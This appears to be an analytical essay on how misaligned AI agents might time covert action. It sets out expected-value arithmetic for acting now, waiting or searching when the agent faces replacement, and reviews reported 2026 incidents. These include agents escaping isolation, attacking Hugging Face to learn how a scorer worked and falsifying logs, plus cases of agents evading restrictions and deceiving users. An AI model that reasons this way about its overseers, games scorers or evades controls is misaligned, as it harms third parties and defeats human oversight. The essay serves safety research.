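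A misaligned system can't always wait for a good chance to act. Companies replace their models, and a model with an unusual aim can't count on its successor sharing it. If it expects to be replaced soon, it may do better to take a poor chance now than to wait for a better one.

Suppose the invoice agent would succeed 5% of the time if it acted now, and 40% of the time once it had read the treasury office's mail. Call the chance that the company replaces it before then *r*. If all the agent cares about is whether its plan succeeds, then

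value of acting now = 0.05

value of waiting = 0.40 × (1 − r)

The two are equal when 1 − r is 0.125, which means r is 87.5%. The agent should act now only if it thinks replacement is more likely than that.

| Chance of replacement first | Chance of success if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | Wait |
| 50% | 20% | Wait |
| 75% | 10% | Wait |
| 87.5% | 5% | Equal |
| 95% | 2% | Act now |

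If the company had an even chance of replacing the agent every four months, the total chance of replacement would reach 87.5% after a year. So an agent that expected to get the treasury mail within a year should wait for it, even at a company that changes models often. But this depends on how much reading the mail would help. If it would only raise the agent's chances from 5% to 10%, the break-even point would fall to 50%, and acting early would be much easier to justify.

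The model leaves out what the agent loses if it fails. If that loss is more than one nineteenth of what the agent would gain from success, acting now with a 5% chance of success is worse than never acting. An agent that is certain to be replaced may have little of its own left to lose, but a failed attempt could lead people to look for the same aim in other copies of it.

It also treats replacement as a total loss. A misaligned agent might expect its successor to share its aim, as in the misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues describe. If the successor has at least a 12.5% chance of sharing that aim, and would also succeed 40% of the time, waiting is at least as good as acting now, however soon the replacement comes.

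The most important omission is probably the option to search for information. Suppose the agent could learn as much from a quick search as from a year of waiting. Searching would then be better than waiting whenever the chance of being caught while searching was lower than the chance of being replaced during that year. For a model that is replaced often, a careful search could easily be better than either a hopeless attempt or a long wait, so we should expect a capable planner that is short of time to search.

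The chance of success does not necessarily rise with time, because an institution can add checks while the agent waits. An agent that puts its chances at 50% when they are really 5% will act immediately, whether or not it expects to be replaced. No one has shown that current AI systems weigh their options this way. An agent may act early only because its training rewarded it for getting things done.

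### From a failed plan to a warning

An uninformed plan that fails is a warning only if someone notices the failure and interprets it correctly. When a person carries out the check, they can notice the failure as it happens. In a test by AISI, the British institute, a maintainer (someone who decides which changes go into a shared piece of software) refused malicious code. The clerk's phone call would work the same way, because the plan would fail in front of somebody who can ask questions. But a maintainer who refuses bad code may not understand why someone submitted it.

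A failed attempt can be harder to notice than a successful one, because people usually discover break-ins from the damage. When the check is automatic, a failure may leave only a line in a log. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press report (Condon, 2026), describes such a case. Transluce, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, noticed the attempt and said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and nobody had settled whose agents they were. The department had said it found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases, as one would expect after an unsuccessful attack.

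OpenAI disclosed other incidents on government sites over the summer. At the Department of Education, its agents found developer keys to access government data, though they collected only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents found freely available information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Because nothing failed and no secret got out, somebody had to compare the agents' actions with their instructions to see that anything was wrong.

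### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of the year involved many capable agents that lacked a fact they needed. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Because of a mistake, some of the tasks were impossible.

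Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

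Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, says that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat for producing the flags. But they didn't know how OpenAI would score them. They concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for a way round this, mostly by trying to alter the software they were attacking, the records or the scoring itself. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. The investigators think the agents attacked it mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

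So the agents chose to get the knowledge they lacked, as a capable planner short of time might be expected to. But as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never set up the check that worried them, and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. Their ignorance led them to recklessly attack an outside company over a check that didn't exist, whereas the manufacturer's agent in the invoice example fails because it doesn't suspect a real one. Keeping an AI system uncertain about its safeguards may therefore provoke searches that do more harm than the plan the safeguards would have stopped.

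Some of the agents also behaved a little like a system that expects replacement. An agent that had seen its flag by cheating considered itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to disqualify it whatever it did next. With little left to lose, such agents sometimes joined experiments that could make them fail their own task, so that the others could learn from the result. The resemblance is only partial, since they were gathering information for the group rather than gambling on their own success.

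The attack gives Bostrom and Goertzel about equal support. The agents' misbehaviour was discovered while their deception was still crude, which is roughly the order Goertzel predicted. They researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records investigators evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. But the agents tried to deceive the scorer almost from the start, and they had far more spare computing power than Goertzel's thesis allows.

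According to an extract quoted under the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, at least one agent recognised another agent's activity as malicious and decided not to take part. If copies of a model can disagree like this and have someone to report to, a large conspiracy is more likely to include a copy that would report it.

### What it took to read the attack correctly

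Someone at Hugging Face who saw only the break-in could reasonably have blamed criminals. To find out what the agents were trying to do, Wijk and colleagues needed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Each transcript was extremely long, so they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and these were often unreliable. Their data missed a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. A commenter on LessWrong criticised those terms and wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

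The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since said an investigation of this kind should establish whether an agent tried to deceive people, whether copies worked together, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation should also look for the cause in the model's training and check whether the developer's remedy addresses it. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so a manufacturer with a dubious invoice is unlikely to pay for a full investigation.

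Even with the transcripts, people disagree about what the attack means. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and perhaps the last that people will get. A commenter on a copy of the post suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their task and found communication and concealment useful. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Removing impossible tasks and isolating agents properly would help a great deal if the simpler explanation is right, but if the attack reflects a tendency that training has built into the models, those fixes would mainly remove the conditions that let people see it.

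### How long discovery took

The delays between action, discovery and disclosure ranged from days to months. The table gives the main known dates. OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes the company's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible, and Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July dates its earliest cases to April.

| What happened | When | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
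|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | 5 days |
| The same attack | From 11 July | OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible | 9 days |
| The same attack | From 11 July | The public got an independent account of the agents' motives on 26 August | 46 days |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
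| An agent gained access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme | 18 June | The news reached the government on 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions on US government sites | Summer | OpenAI disclosed the incidents on 25 September | Probably weeks or months |

The attack on Hugging Face became public within days, but it was close to the easiest kind of attack to notice, because it involved hundreds of agents and the victim was a technology company. The Medicare case took 12 weeks to reach the government. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 60% in those 12 weeks, so the people who get such a warning are already dealing with stronger models than the one that caused it.

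The table also includes only the incidents that somebody discovered. The average delay for all incidents must be longer, because some have still not been discovered.

### Strategy or incompetence

Failures are even harder to interpret correctly outside the laboratory. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for real cases in which AI systems covertly pursued aims their users had not intended. They searched the social network X for posts that mentioned an AI system and contained a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model narrowed about 3.4 million posts to 183,420. A stronger model scored each of these from 0 to 9 on how clearly it showed scheming or related behaviour. A score of 5 meant that a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than a mundane one, though the evidence might be partial or the behaviour minor.

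Removing duplicates left 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. Nearly three quarters scored 5, the minimum for inclusion. Only one scored 8, none scored 9, and none was catastrophic. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, much faster than the number of posts on the subject, but people were also using more agents and may have got better at reporting incidents.

Two cases from the collection show why the judgement is difficult. In one, a coding agent understood that it was forbidden to delete certain files, and found a way around the restriction that blocked it. In the other, a user told an agent to clear a cache, and it deleted the entire contents of a drive, including years of photographs, apparently because it misunderstood what to delete. Both users lost files, and without a record of the agents' reasoning, the two cases would look much the same.

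A long deception isn't necessarily planned either. Over several months, the chatbot Grok told a user about review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that did not exist. Shaffer Shane and colleagues class this as strategic deception, but the chatbot had nothing obvious to gain. It may only have kept giving answers that fitted its earlier ones, with no purpose beyond the next reply.

Even experts don't fully agree on such cases. When two researchers scored 52 posts, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for a judgement of this kind, but it leaves room for dispute about individual cases.

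To avoid exaggerating, the researchers told the scoring model to assume a mundane error when in doubt. That rule is sensible for counting incidents but poor for catching a misaligned system that fails out of ignorance, because a plan that fails because the system lacked a fact often looks like a mistake. An invoice from a supplier that doesn't answer the phone might be a fraud, or the agent might have confused two companies. Most accounts departments would probably also assume an error, correct the entry and move on.

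The incident that scored 8 was easier to interpret. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and the maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him by name. He described the episode publicly, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not ask for anything like this. The incident was easier to interpret because a person had refused the agent directly, the agent had responded in public, and its owner was willing to publish the evidence. Those conditions will often be missing. If the agent had quietly tried another project instead, the incident would not be in the collection.

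### What the incidents leave untested

Most of the 2026 incidents began with a test or a task that people had assigned. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a benchmark, and the ones on the government sites were collecting information. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. The incidents show that agents will break rules, coordinate and conceal things to finish a job, but they are weak evidence about a system prepared to pursue its own aim for a year.

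The agents also had no opportunity to wait, since many of the runs in the Hugging Face attack ended within days. The expected-value example implies that an agent in that position, like an invoice agent certain to be replaced next week, should not wait. An agent that works in the same office for two years and keeps its notes from day to day can wait, so it faces a different choice. METR found that internal agents in early 2026 could start small rogue deployments but not robust ones. This suggests that the agents in the attack would have struggled with a long plan anyway, though later models may not.

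A system that does its job well while waiting to act on a hidden long-term aim does not cause incidents. The incident record for 2026 would therefore look much the same whether several deployed models had such an aim or none did.

The experiments Goertzel proposed could help answer this question. Researchers could place copies of an agent in a mock company and give them an aim that conflicts with their instructions. They could tell some copies that they will be replaced tomorrow and others that they will get the finance department's mail next month. If the first group acted or searched while the second behaved perfectly, that would be good evidence that the agent was weighing its chances. The researchers would have supplied the aim themselves, though, and an agent that recognised the test might behave well in both groups.
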